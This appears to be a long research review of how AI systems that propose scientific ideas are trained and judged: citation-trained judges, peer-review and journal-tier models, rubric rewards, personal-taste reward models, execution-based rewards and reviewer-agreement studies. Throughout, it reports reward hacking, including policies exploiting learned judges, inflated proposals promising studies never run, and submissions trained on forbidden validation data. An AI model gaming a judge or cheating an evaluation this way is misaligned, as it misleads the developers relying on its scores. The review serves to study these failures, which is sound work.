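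The Scientific Judge model reads the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers, writes out its reasoning and predicts which paper has more citations. GRPO training gives it a reward of 1 for the right choice and 0 for the wrong one, as it would for a mathematics problem with two possible answers.

The table shows accuracy in percent for two Qwen3 models, before and after this training. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and counted the pair as correct only if the model was right both times. Random guessing would score 25 percent, and always choosing the paper shown first would score 0.

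| Test | Pairs | 4B before | 4B after | 30B before | 30B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out papers | 1,000 | 58.1 | 77.3 | 69.7 | 82.7 |
| Papers from 2025 | 904 | 64.7 | 80.9 | 71.7 | 83.1 |
| Biology preprints | 160 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 65.0 | 70.6 |
| Conference review scores | 611 | 65.3 | 79.4 | 76.8 | 88.5 |

GPT-5.4 scored 81.6 on the first test without special training, only slightly below the larger judge, and it outscored the larger judge in computer science (87.5 to 83.5).

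The judge still performed well on papers from 2025, which came out after its training data ended. But Tong and colleagues counted those papers' citations in July 2026, about 7 to 19 months after publication, so the test measures early attention more than the long-term impact they set out to predict.

It transferred less well to other fields. A 30-billion-parameter judge trained only on computer science improved from 64.4 to 70.9 percent on physics, while the judge trained on every field reached 81.2 percent. The larger model's gain on biology was nine pairs.

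A judge might also do well by picking papers that seem to come from famous groups. To check, the researchers built 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same professor, and 245 in which the papers were on very similar topics. Both Qwen3 models still improved by 8 to 12 points, so reputation and topic don't explain most of the gain.

### An idea generator rewarded by the judge

Tong and colleagues then used the 4-billion-parameter judge to train a second model, Scientific Thinker. It reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and writes a title and abstract for a follow-up. For each paper it writes eight ideas, and the judge compares every idea with every other. An idea's reward is the share of comparisons it wins:

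$$r_i=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}s(o_i,o_j)$$

G is the number of ideas, and s is 1 if the judge prefers idea i to idea j and 0 otherwise. If the judge ranks four ideas consistently, their rewards are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and their GRPO advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Every group has a winner, so the policy always learns something, but this also means the best of four bad ideas gets the same reward as the best of four good ones.

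The researchers evaluated the ideas by asking GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro which of two would be cited more, and taking the majority vote. The trained 30-billion-parameter model beat its untrained version in 81.5 percent of comparisons, and in 83.0 percent when the starting papers were newer than any in its training. In a control that used the untrained 4-billion-parameter model as the judge during training, the win rates were already 73.0 and 70.5 percent. Most of the improvement therefore came from training against a language-model judge of any kind, and the citation data added roughly 9 to 13 points.

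Nobody carried out any of the ideas. The three-model panel picked the more cited of two *real* papers 84.4 percent of the time, which Tong and colleagues offer as evidence that its votes are reliable. But nobody had optimised those papers to score well with a language model, and Scientific Thinker had trained on nearly the same question that the panel answered. As with the policies that learned to raise their PRM scores, a high score from another model is weak evidence of better work.

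### Is a citation count an outcome?

A citation count is better described as a delayed judgment by the research community than as a measured result, and Tong and colleagues themselves call it a "community verdict". A program can count citations, but each one records another researcher's decision that a paper was worth mentioning, so a good paper that nobody notices gets none. The result of a unit test, by contrast, doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of the code.

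The delay is useful because the people who cite a paper have seen its results, and some have tried to build on them. An expert rating a proposal has neither advantage. But citations also reward popular topics and well-known venues. Pairing papers by subfield and date removes some of this bias. *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (September 2026) instead accounts for age by training its reward model on citation levels adjusted for the year of publication.

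Citations and reviews also overlap a good deal. The citation-trained judge had never trained on reviews, but it did better on pairs ranked by reviewers' scores from ICLR, a machine-learning conference, than on pairs ranked by citations (last row of the table above). The ICLR pairs were easy, since they came from the best- and worst-reviewed tenth of each year's submissions, but the judge had still learned much of what reviewers like.

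### Reviews first, then citations

Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ReviewGuard*, come closest to comparing expert judgment with citations, because they trained one model on both in turn. They first fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model to imitate peer reviews from a collection of 20,861 AI papers. They then trained it further with GRPO on accepted papers, using the reward

$$R=10-1.8\,|r-\hat c|+4\cdot\mathbb{1}[c>150 \text{ and } r\ge 7],\qquad \hat c=\min(10,\,c/5)$$

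where r is the model's rating from 1 to 10 and c is the number of citations. A paper with 20 citations has a target of 4, so a rating of 4 earns 10 and a rating of 6 earns 6.4. For a paper with 200 citations the target is 10. A rating of 6 earns only 2.8, while a rating of 7 collects the bonus and earns 8.6.

The main test used the 1,000 most-cited papers that a conference had rejected and another venue later published. The first row shows the rank correlation between ratings and citations, and the second shows the share of highly cited rejected papers rated at least 7.

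| | Human reviewers | After training on reviews | After training on citations too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with citations | 0.492 | 0.681 | 0.776 |
| Highly cited papers "rescued" (%) | 1.8 | 4.7 | 10.2 |
| Average rating | 5.11 | 5.57 | 6.08 |

The model trained on reviews and then citations beat the one trained on reviews alone, but no model was trained on citations alone, so the comparison can't show that citations are the better training signal. The test also treated citations as the truth, which favours the model trained on them. If the researchers had scored both models on agreement with new reviews, the order might well have reversed.

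The rescue rate is also hard to interpret because the final model rates nearly all papers higher than the reviewers did, including the least-cited tenth (5.37 against 5.06), so more papers of every kind will pass a fixed cutoff of 7. Rasool and colleagues don't report how many rarely cited papers the model would also have rescued. They define highly cited papers as the top 12 percent of 2,365, with at least 120 citations each. That would be 284 papers, yet those ranked 101st to 200th average only 46.7 citations. The 120-citation minimum and this average can't both be right unless the citation counts come from different dates.

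Strangely, a model trained to imitate reviewers predicted citations much better than the reviewers did. It may have averaged out their individual quirks, and may also have recognised some of the papers. The best example of the model correcting the reviewers is MMBench, a benchmark that they rated 5.25 and the final model rated 7.70. Other researchers went on to cite it 1,618 times. MMBench had been public for months when Qwen2 came out, so the model's pretraining data could have included text about it.

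Other developers use reviews as they are. *AlphaResearch* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on ICLR reviews from 2017 to 2024. The model filters a research agent's ideas using a cutoff halfway between the conference's acceptance and rejection scores.

### Learning from where papers were published

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, trained models on editors' decisions instead of citations, because citations take years to build up and depend on prestige and personal networks. With experts' help, they sorted the journals of eight social sciences into four tiers. They reduced each article to a short pitch containing its question and theoretical framing, without the methods, results, authors or journal. The models had to predict the journal's tier from the pitch.

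After training on a few thousand pitches per field, the best model in each field scored between 55.0 percent (public administration) and 85.5 percent (psychology), compared with 25 percent for guessing. Two leading general models averaged 34.3 and 30.9 percent. On the 10 percent of pitches where the trained models' predictions were most confident, their accuracy averaged 94.6 percent.

In management, 48 journal editors and board members each judged eight of the same pitches. Individually, they were right 36.2 percent of the time. Their majority vote was right on 41.6 percent of the 89 pitches without a tie, while the best trained model scored 59.2 percent on all 120. The comparison was uneven because the model was trained on 4,479 labelled examples and the editors had studied none. The editors who originally accepted these papers had also seen the methods and results, which may have determined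 their decisions. The study therefore shows that a model can learn a field's publishing habits, but it provides little evidence about whether editors have poor judgment.

Those habits may include shallow ones, such as the topics and phrasing that each journal prefers. Gong and colleagues argue against this because untrained models score near chance, but training is what would teach a model such cues. Their compression test is more informative. When they cut the management pitches down to brief statements of the idea, a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 fell only from 55.0 to 49.2 percent. The much smaller GPT-4.1-nano fell from 57.5 to 33.3 percent, apparently because it had relied on details of the write-up.

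They also found that reinforcement learning with written reasoning, the method behind Scientific Judge, reached only 40.3 percent in management. They suggest that this kind of judgment is hard to put into words. Tong and colleagues got good results from the same approach with about 160 times as many examples, so a shortage of data could also explain the low score.

A journal's tier is the pooled judgment of many expert editors and reviewers, made after the work was finished. It is available earlier than most citations, but it doesn't measure whether the research was right or useful.

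### Rubrics drawn from finished papers

Published papers also record what their authors thought a good study needed. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, had a language model read each paper and extract a research goal and a rubric of ten things that a good plan should include. One goal was to improve the documentation that language models use when they call software tools. Its rubric required a fully automatic method and a way to decide when to stop revising.

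The policy, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, was given only the goal and wrote a plan of up to 750 words. A frozen copy of the same model graded the plan using the rubric. An item counted as satisfied only if the plan met it and the relevant part of the plan followed all seven general guidelines, such as being specific and not wasting effort. The reward was the share of items satisfied, minus a penalty for plans that were too long. The grader didn't need to be stronger than the policy because only the grader had the rubric.

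This work has the best human evaluation in this group. Twenty-five machine-learning experts compared plans from before and after training on 100 goals. Three experts judged each goal, at 45 minutes per comparison, for a total of 225 hours. They preferred the trained model's plan 70 percent of the time, and the average score rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10 after training. But they preferred the trained model's plans on feasibility only 36.4 percent of the time, and found them somewhat less clear to carry out.

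The grader's scores did not reflect this loss. After about 120 training steps they kept rising, but scores from a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, no longer rose with them, and the plans filled up with unnecessary detail. Goel and colleagues used the checkpoint from step 100.

The experts expected the trained model's plans to lead to better research in 73.4 percent of comparisons, but nobody carried out the plans to test this. The rubric may also be a poor guide to real research. Short solutions summarised from the papers satisfied only 24.1 percent of its items, while a trained 4-billion-parameter model satisfied 29.7 percent. The researchers attribute the low score to vague summaries. That is plausible, but how a good real plan would score is still unknown.

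The method doesn't train models to judge which goal to pursue either. Goel and colleagues deliberately leave that to the human researcher.

### One researcher's ratings

Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, train a separate system for each researcher, whereas judging ideas by a rubric or citation count assumes that good taste is roughly the same for everyone. They collected 400 real research requests and had five language models write 2,000 ideas in response. Two PhD researchers rated every idea from −2 to 2, and three language models, acting as stand-in researchers, scored the same ideas. At one minute per idea, the rating would take each PhD researcher about 33 hours.

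For each rater, they trained a 27-billion-parameter reward model to predict the ratings. When the first PhD researcher had rated two ideas differently, the reward model trained on that researcher's ratings picked the preferred idea 76.6 percent of the time, and the one trained on the other PhD researcher's ratings picked it 74.7 percent of the time. For the second researcher, the figures were 80.0 and 74.6 percent. Most of what the models learned was therefore common to both researchers. Reward models trained on the language models' ratings did much worse, at 54 to 67 percent for the first researcher and 46 to 62 percent for the second. They also received a literature review as input, which may explain part of the gap, but the result is a warning against using a language model in place of an expert.

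The reward model then trained an 8-billion-parameter policy to write new ideas. To stop the policy from winning through salesmanship, another model first rewrote each idea in neutral language, removing promotional wording and unsupported certainty while keeping the scientific content. "Our breakthrough method will eliminate errors", for instance, might become "the method aims to reduce errors". The reward model scored the rewritten version, and GRPO applied the result to the policy's original text. The full reward was

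$$R=s_{\text{taste}}-\sum_{d=1}^{5}\frac{4-s_d}{4}-p_{\text{format}}-p_{\text{length}}$$

Here s_taste is the reward model's score. Each s_d is a score from 0 to 4 that a general quality judge gives for faithfulness to earlier work, novelty, feasibility, significance or coherence. Suppose one idea has a taste score of 4.5 and scores 3 on all five qualities. Its reward is 4.5 − 1.25 = 3.25. Another has a taste score of 4.8 but relies on invented evidence, so it scores 0 for faithfulness and 3 on the rest. Its reward is 4.8 − 2 = 2.8. The quality penalties can total 5, while training raised the average taste score by only 0.6 to 1.1 points, so the penalties can easily outweigh personal taste.

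The ablations suggest that they did. One of the stand-in researchers, GPT-5.6 Terra, compared ideas from the full system with ideas from versions that lacked one part.

| Part removed | Preferred the full system |
|---|---|
| Quality judge | 69 of 76 |
| Reward model for the researcher's taste | 51 of 76 |
| Neutral rewording | 45 of 76 |

Removing the general quality judge hurt results far more than removing the model of the researcher's preferences. A policy trained on those preferences alone presumably learned to get high scores from the reward model with poor ideas. The benefit of neutral rewording is uncertain, since a split of 45 to 31 could easily arise by chance. All three results come from a language model's preferences, and neither PhD researcher took part in the ablations.

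Both compared their own system's ideas with those of GPT-4.1, a general model from 2025. One preferred their own system's ideas in 19 of 30 pairs, and the other did in 17 of 30. The combined result, 36 of 60, is within the range expected by chance.

### Fifteen comparisons and some hindsight

Rating 2,000 ideas is more than most experts would agree to. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, ask each researcher for only 15 choices between two proposals. Their system first scores every proposal on six criteria, including novelty, generality and importance. It then predicts a choice from the differences:

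$$U=w^{\top}x+\sum_{r}\alpha_r\,\phi_r$$

x holds the differences between the two proposals' scores, w holds the weight a researcher gives to each criterion, and the second term adds rules for special cases. Suppose proposal A is 2 points more novel and proposal B is 1 point more general. A researcher with weights of 0.3 for novelty and 0.8 for generality gets U = 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 and picks B. One with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 gets 1.2 − 0.4 = +0.8 and picks A.

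The system learns from hindsight before it uses any personal data. A "student" model judges proposals using only information available when they could have been written. When it misjudges one, a "teacher" model uses later evidence, such as results, follow-up papers and citations, to revise the student's written scoring guide and rules. A filter rejects any revision that reveals the outcome. The finished system therefore applies lessons from later evidence without seeing that evidence for the proposal it is judging.

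To test the system, seven quantum-algorithm researchers each made ten further choices. The system scored 0.693 when choices were weighted by the researchers' confidence, compared with 0.479 for a language model that had the 15 earlier choices in its prompt. The shared starting point scored 0.680 before it was adjusted to each researcher, so personalisation added very little on average.

The effect of hindsight itself is harder to assess. In a test with a smaller model, giving the teacher access to later evidence raised agreement with a reference set of preferences from 0.533 to 0.667. All the published scores on that test are multiples of 1/30, which suggests that it used about 30 pairs and that the gain was four pairs. Another difficulty is that a panel of language models supplied the reference preferences.

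The researchers also tried Scientific Judge, the citation-trained model, as the shared starting point. After the same 15 choices, it scored 0.644, compared with 0.693 for their own starting point. So learning to predict citations helped somewhat in predicting individuals' choices, but with 70 test pairs the difference is only suggestive.

### Rewards from running the experiment

The only systems here with a measured result in the strict sense work on small machine-learning problems, where testing an idea takes hours or less. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), a policy proposes a change to a training method, and a program turns the idea into code and runs it. For one task the reward is the resulting model's accuracy, and for another it is 1 divided by its loss (prediction error). An idea whose code fails gets a reward of 0. According to *Continually self-improving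 AI* (2026), testing one batch of ideas used 256 processors at once for the first task and 1,024 for the second.

Training raised the average reward but not the best reward in each round. Failed runs scored zero, which probably explains part of this. If half of a policy's ideas crash and the rest score 0.5, the average is 0.25. The policy can double that average by proposing only simple changes that are sure to run and score 0.5, even though none of them is better than its earlier ideas. Consistent with this, ideas that followed longer reasoning ran successfully less often. In research, the best idea usually matters more than the average one, so a reward can favor the wrong ideas even when it measures results accurately.

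Judging ideas from their text has the opposite weakness, because no one tests the ideas. Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, gave a judge 26 pairs of ideas, each made up of a version its authors had carried out and an untested rewrite. The judge preferred the rewrite in ten pairs, and letting it search the literature did not prevent this. Li and Chen propose recording how real projects develop, including which result or paper prompted each change of plan and why the researcher made it. Such records could supply step-by-step training data for research, which none of the other systems has. Li and Chen have documented eight projects so far.

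### Has anyone compared the two sources directly?

None of these studies compares a model trained on expert ratings with the same model trained on measured results. Most of the systems are also tested on the same kind of signal they were trained on.

| Training signal | Main test |
|---|---|
| Citations | Citations, then language models' predictions of citations |
| Peer reviews, then citations | Citations |
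| Journal tiers | Journal tiers |
| Rubrics from papers | Experts' preferences between plans |
| One person's ratings | The same person's or model's preferences |
| Later evidence, then one person's choices | The same person's choices |
| Results of experiments | Results of experiments |

High scores in the right-hand column therefore show that a model can learn whichever signal it is trained on, but not which signal is the better guide to worthwhile research. *ReviewGuard*'s collection has both review scores and citation counts for many of the same papers, so the first half of an experiment to compare them would be easy. Researchers could train one copy of a model on each signal, with the same method, and test both copies on both signals. The second half would take much more work, because it needs a test independent of both signals, such as carrying out the ideas that each model prefers.

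## How to weight expert ratings against research results

Without a direct comparison of expert ratings and measured research results, advice on combining them has to rely on indirect evidence. The experiments in mathematics and coding may be a poor guide because a program can check a competition answer against a known one quickly and as often as needed.

Research results come slowly. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had researchers carry out 43 ideas for prompting language models, a topic chosen partly because such projects are quick. Each idea still took 103 hours on average. At that rate, testing one idea for each attempt R1-Zero made in training would take about 550 million hours.

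The results are also noisy, because the same training recipe gives different scores on different runs. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared 24 human experts with 20 language models at designing machine-learning experiments. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied between repeated runs and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run.

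Real research often lacks a clear score too. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring function on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times that of the best human expert to 0.54 times. The experts had access to the scoring function, though, and four tasks are too few to establish the size of the drop.

### How often reviewers agree

Peer review provides the best evidence on how much experts agree. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) analyses the first experiment, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the second.

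| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed twice | 166 | 882 |
| Split decisions (%) | 25.9 | 23.0 |
| Split decisions expected by chance (%) | 37.5 | 35.1 |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected (%) | 49.4 | 50.6 |
| Correlation between the committees' scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

The 2021 figure for split decisions includes 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing their reviews, and counts them as agreements. Without those papers, the committees split on 26.6 percent. The NeurIPS organisers also noted that committees accepted a smaller share of the duplicated papers than of the others (22.7 against 25.8 percent), perhaps because authors in the experiment behaved differently.

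More recent reviews look similar. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) estimated from public scores that two committees would have disagreed on 20 to 25 percent of ICLR papers between 2017 and 2025, with no clear trend. The true rate may be higher, since Huang's method gave 21.9 percent for NeurIPS, where the observed rate was 26.6 percent.

The committees agreed least about which papers were the best. In 2021 the two committees picked 29 and 25 of the duplicated papers for talks or other special attention, and only three papers were on both lists. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to use ratings to identify the best ideas.

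Cortes and Lawrence split each 2014 score into three parts: the opinion that a paper's reviewers shared (variance 1.28), how generous each reviewer was in general (0.24), and each reviewer's own opinion of that paper (1.27). After correcting for generosity, about half the remaining variation in scores was personal opinion.

The half that raters share may still be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence point out that committees would be consistent but wrong if they accepted papers for having many references. *APRES* (2026) found that model judges disagreed less often than human committees, especially when both judges came from the same model family, but this could be because the judges had the same blind spots.

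Cortes and Lawrence compared reviewers' scores with citations seven years later. The correlation was 0.05 for accepted papers, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 0.22 for the 680 rejected papers they could trace. They concluded that reviewers were better at spotting weak papers than strong ones. Part of the difference may arise because accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and a narrow range of scores weakens any correlation.

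### Ratings before and after the work

Those reviewers were judging finished papers. Si and colleagues tested how well ratings hold up when experts see only the idea. They took 43 ideas that experts had already rated, 19 from human researchers and 24 from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and randomly assigned them to people who carried them out. Another group of experts then reviewed the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from. The scores are out of 10.

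| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Experts expected the AI ideas to work better than the human ideas, but the AI ideas ended up scoring slightly lower. That final difference could be chance, but the AI ideas' scores also fell more than the human ideas' scores, and this difference is statistically significant on all four measures. On average, the experts' predictions of effectiveness were about right for human ideas and almost two points too high for AI ideas.

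Even within each group, early overall scores were only weakly correlated with later ones (0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas). These figures are imprecise because there were so few projects, and some of the mismatch reflects disagreement among reviewers, since the later scores are also ratings. Of the later scores, effectiveness comes closest to a measured result, because reviewers could see how each method had performed against its baselines.

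A proposal can earn credit for work that never happens. One AI-generated idea promised a study with native speakers of several languages, which was a major reason reviewers found it exciting. The person carrying it out replaced the study with a language-model judge to save time and money. The same thing happened to five other AI-generated ideas and no human-written ones. Leaving out all six didn't change the overall finding, but a policy trained on such ratings could easily learn to promise expensive studies.

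### Can experts predict which method will win?

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked experts in language processing which of two methods from published papers had performed better on a set of benchmarks. Twenty-five experts judged 45 pairs, with five experts on each pair. Their majority vote was right on 48.9 percent of the pairs, no better than chance.

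Using only the most accurate expert on each topic raised this to 60.0 percent, but the researchers picked those experts by their scores on the same pairs. Individual experts agreed with the majority 75.1 percent of the time, though five people guessing at random would agree with their own majority 69 percent of the time.

After training on 6,000 older comparisons, a version of GPT-4.1 that could search earlier papers got 64.4 percent of the same pairs right. Before this training, GPT-4.1 had also been near chance. The trained version got 77 percent on the full test of 1,585 pairs, so the 45 pairs were probably harder than average. The model trained on measured results therefore beat the experts, but by only seven correct answers out of 45.

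Experts may be better than models at knowing when they can predict a result. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau et al., 2026) contains 405 questions about the outcomes of recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Experts answered about 20 percent correctly, but their accuracy ranged from about 5 percent on outcomes they considered unpredictable without running the experiment to about 80 percent on those they considered most predictable. The models tested, from early 2026 or before, were right about 20 percent of the time however predictable they considered the outcome.

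Some errors in expert ratings are also systematic. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, had 6,749 scientists rate AI-written hypotheses based on the scientists' own papers. The scientists were more willing to adopt hypotheses that resembled their own, even though they rated these as less novel. Adding more raters with the same preference wouldn't correct this bias.

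### A formula for the weight

A simple model illustrates how these errors affect the weight a rating deserves. Its numbers are invented, not estimated from the studies above.

Suppose an idea has a true value that nobody can observe. An expert's rating equals that value plus an unknown bias b and a random error with variance σ_e². A measured result equals the true value plus a random error with variance σ_o². The two random errors are independent. If the rating gets weight w and the result gets 1 − w, the average squared error of the combined score is

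$$w^2(\sigma_e^2+b^2)+(1-w)^2\sigma_o^2$$

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight on the rating:

$$w^{*}=\frac{\sigma_o^2}{\sigma_o^2+\sigma_e^2+b^2}$$

Suppose σ_e = 1, b = 0.5 and σ_o = 3, so a single result is much noisier than a rating. The rating's weight is then 9/(9 + 1 + 0.25) = 0.88. Averaging 16 independent results divides their variance by 16, to 0.56, which lowers the weight to 0.31. If a policy instead learns to exploit the rater and b rises to 3, the weight with one result is 9/(9 + 1 + 9) = 0.47. The last three columns give the typical (root-mean-square) error.

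| Situation | Weight on rating | Rating alone | Result alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One result, small bias | 0.88 | 1.12 | 3.00 | 1.05 |
| Sixteen results, small bias | 0.31 | 1.12 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| One result, large bias | 0.47 | 3.16 | 3.00 | 2.18 |

A developer who kept the weight at 0.88 after the bias had grown would have a typical error of 2.80 instead of 2.18. Hiring more raters would hardly help, because averaging their ratings removes their disagreements but not the bias they share. With the large bias, averaging 16 experts raises the best weight only from 0.47 to 0.50.

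The weight of 0.88 also depends on the expert being fairly accurate. When σ_e is 1, an expert comparing two ideas whose true values differ by 1 would pick the better one 76 percent of the time. When σ_e is 3, the expert would pick it 59 percent of the time, close to what the best experts managed in the study by Wen and colleagues, and the weight drops to 0.49. Noisy results alone therefore don't justify relying on ratings, which may be just as noisy.

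### What the formula leaves out

The model assumes that results are right on average, but a benchmark can favour the wrong method every time, and repeating the experiment doesn't correct this. If the results share an unknown bias of 1, unrelated to the rater's, the variance of their average increases by the square of that bias. With 16 results, the weight on the rating then rises from 0.31 to 0.56.

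Expert ratings and research results can also share errors. For example, experts may favor methods that suit a popular benchmark, and the experiment may use the same benchmark. If the two errors have a correlation of 0.3, the best weight on the rating in the first example rises from 0.88 to 0.97, and the combined score is barely more accurate than the rating alone. Agreement between the rating and the result would then look like confirmation but add almost no information.

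A bigger problem is that the two signals may not measure the same thing. Suppose a careful experiment finds that an idea doesn't work, and earns 9 for rigour and 2 for results. A careless one lets test data leak into training and gets a record score, earning 2 for rigour and 9 for results. With equal weights, both get 5.5. No choice of weights fixes this, because the developer can't tell from a single number that they should trust the first experiment and repeat the second.

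Cortes and Lawrence suspected that the NeurIPS quality score combined different qualities in this way, and suggested separate scores for clarity, rigour, significance and originality. Answers to a separate 2014 question about potential impact correlated with citations slightly better than the quality score did, at 0.16 for accepted papers.

Finally, the model estimates the value of one idea, whereas training compares many. GRPO subtracts the group's average, so overrating every idea by two points wouldn't affect training. Biases that differ between ideas, such as extra credit for promising a large human study, do cause harm. The bias b also changes during training, because any weight on the rating rewards the policy for finding whatever the rater overvalues.

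### Does the advice fit mathematics and coding?

An answer check in mathematics has almost no noise, so the formula gives ratings almost no weight. That fits DeepMind's and DeepSeek's results for final answers. But the formula assumes that ratings and results measure the same quantity, so it doesn't account for the faulty reasoning that remained after answer-only training in DeepMind's experiment. It also doesn't cover problems on which every attempt fails, where even a mediocre rating can be useful.

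The growth of b matches what happened when policies learned to exploit step scores, and the one experiment that lowered the process weight during training had some success. But it would be a mistake to give a weight of 0.47 to a rating that the policy is already exploiting. A gate that counts the rating only when the measured result is good limits the damage better than giving the rating a smaller weight in a sum.

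In coding, tests give consistent results but are often wrong. The formula can account for this with a bias term for results, which gives a reviewer some weight even when the tests return the same verdict every time. A survey, *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), recommends starting from the strongest check available and building the reward around execution where running the code takes few resources. One method it describes is another gate, which gives the preference reward only if the code runs successfully.

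Research differs from mathematics in several ways that weaken the analogy. The people who labelled steps for DeepMind and OpenAI could see the right answer, which a researcher rating a new proposal can't. A sound research project can fail because its hypothesis is false, so rewarding results would do less to encourage sound work than it does in mathematics. R1-Zero's training could also average out noise over millions of attempts, which is impossible when each idea takes 103 hours.

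The danger of training against a learned judge should carry over from mathematics to research, since it comes from the optimisation rather than the subject. If anything, it is worse in research. Developers in mathematics could see the problem when accuracy fell, but a research policy might produce appealing proposals for years before anyone noticed a problem.

### Filtering, choosing and auditing

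The NeurIPS evidence suggests that a developer can use expert ratings only to remove unsound work and let results rank the rest, rather than adding the ratings to the reward. The filter should be lenient, because the most cited paper that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 has more citations than all but two of those it accepted. A reasonable model is the conference's rule for papers reviewed by two committees, which accepted a paper if either committee recommended it and nobody found a fatal flaw. Raters from different backgrounds would also help, since they are less likely to reject the same unfamiliar ideas.

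Ratings can also help decide which experiments to run, with the reward still coming from the results. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) tested language models as raters on 288 ideas for improving or worsening small machine-learning systems. Predictions from the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, explained 49 percent of the variation in outcomes. If predictions and outcomes follow a bell curve, the idea it ranks highest would beat the average idea by about 70 percent as much as the best idea does. Predictions this accurate can help set priorities, but they can't replace the experiments.

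Trained predictors can do this screening with little compute. *MLE-World* (2026) reports using at least 13 times less GPU time than general models prompted to make the same predictions. A citation-trained judge such as the one from Tong and colleagues could also rank ideas, but citations are a slow and indirect kind of result. Human experts could then focus on questions with little past data. Sehwag and colleagues' results suggest asking experts how predictable each outcome is and running the experiments they are unsure about.

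If ratings are used to screen ideas for testing, giving untested ideas a reward of zero still trains the policy to please the judge. It is safer to leave those ideas out of training and to test a few at random, whatever their ratings. The random tests would also show how biased and noisy the ratings are, which a developer needs to know before using any weighting formula.

The third use is to check results that look too good. Suppose 100 equally good ideas each get one noisy result, with σ_o at 3 as before. The best-looking idea will appear about 7.5 units better than it is, by luck. Repeating its experiment 16 times and averaging only the new results would cut the typical error to 0.75. An expert can look for problems that repetition won't reveal, such as leaked test data.

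Jaffe and Sherburn used a language model to review every submission in their experiments for cheating, and they confirmed each flagged case by hand before discarding it. A third of the invalid submissions had trained on the validation data, which the rules forbade. If every submission from a run was invalid, they gave the run the score of a deliberately weak baseline.

An audit like this can lower a reward but never raise it, so a policy can't earn more than its results did by impressing the auditor, though it could still learn to hide its cheating. Auditing only successes also gives no reward to a careful project that failed, which may be able to earn credit only through an expert's rating of its rigour.
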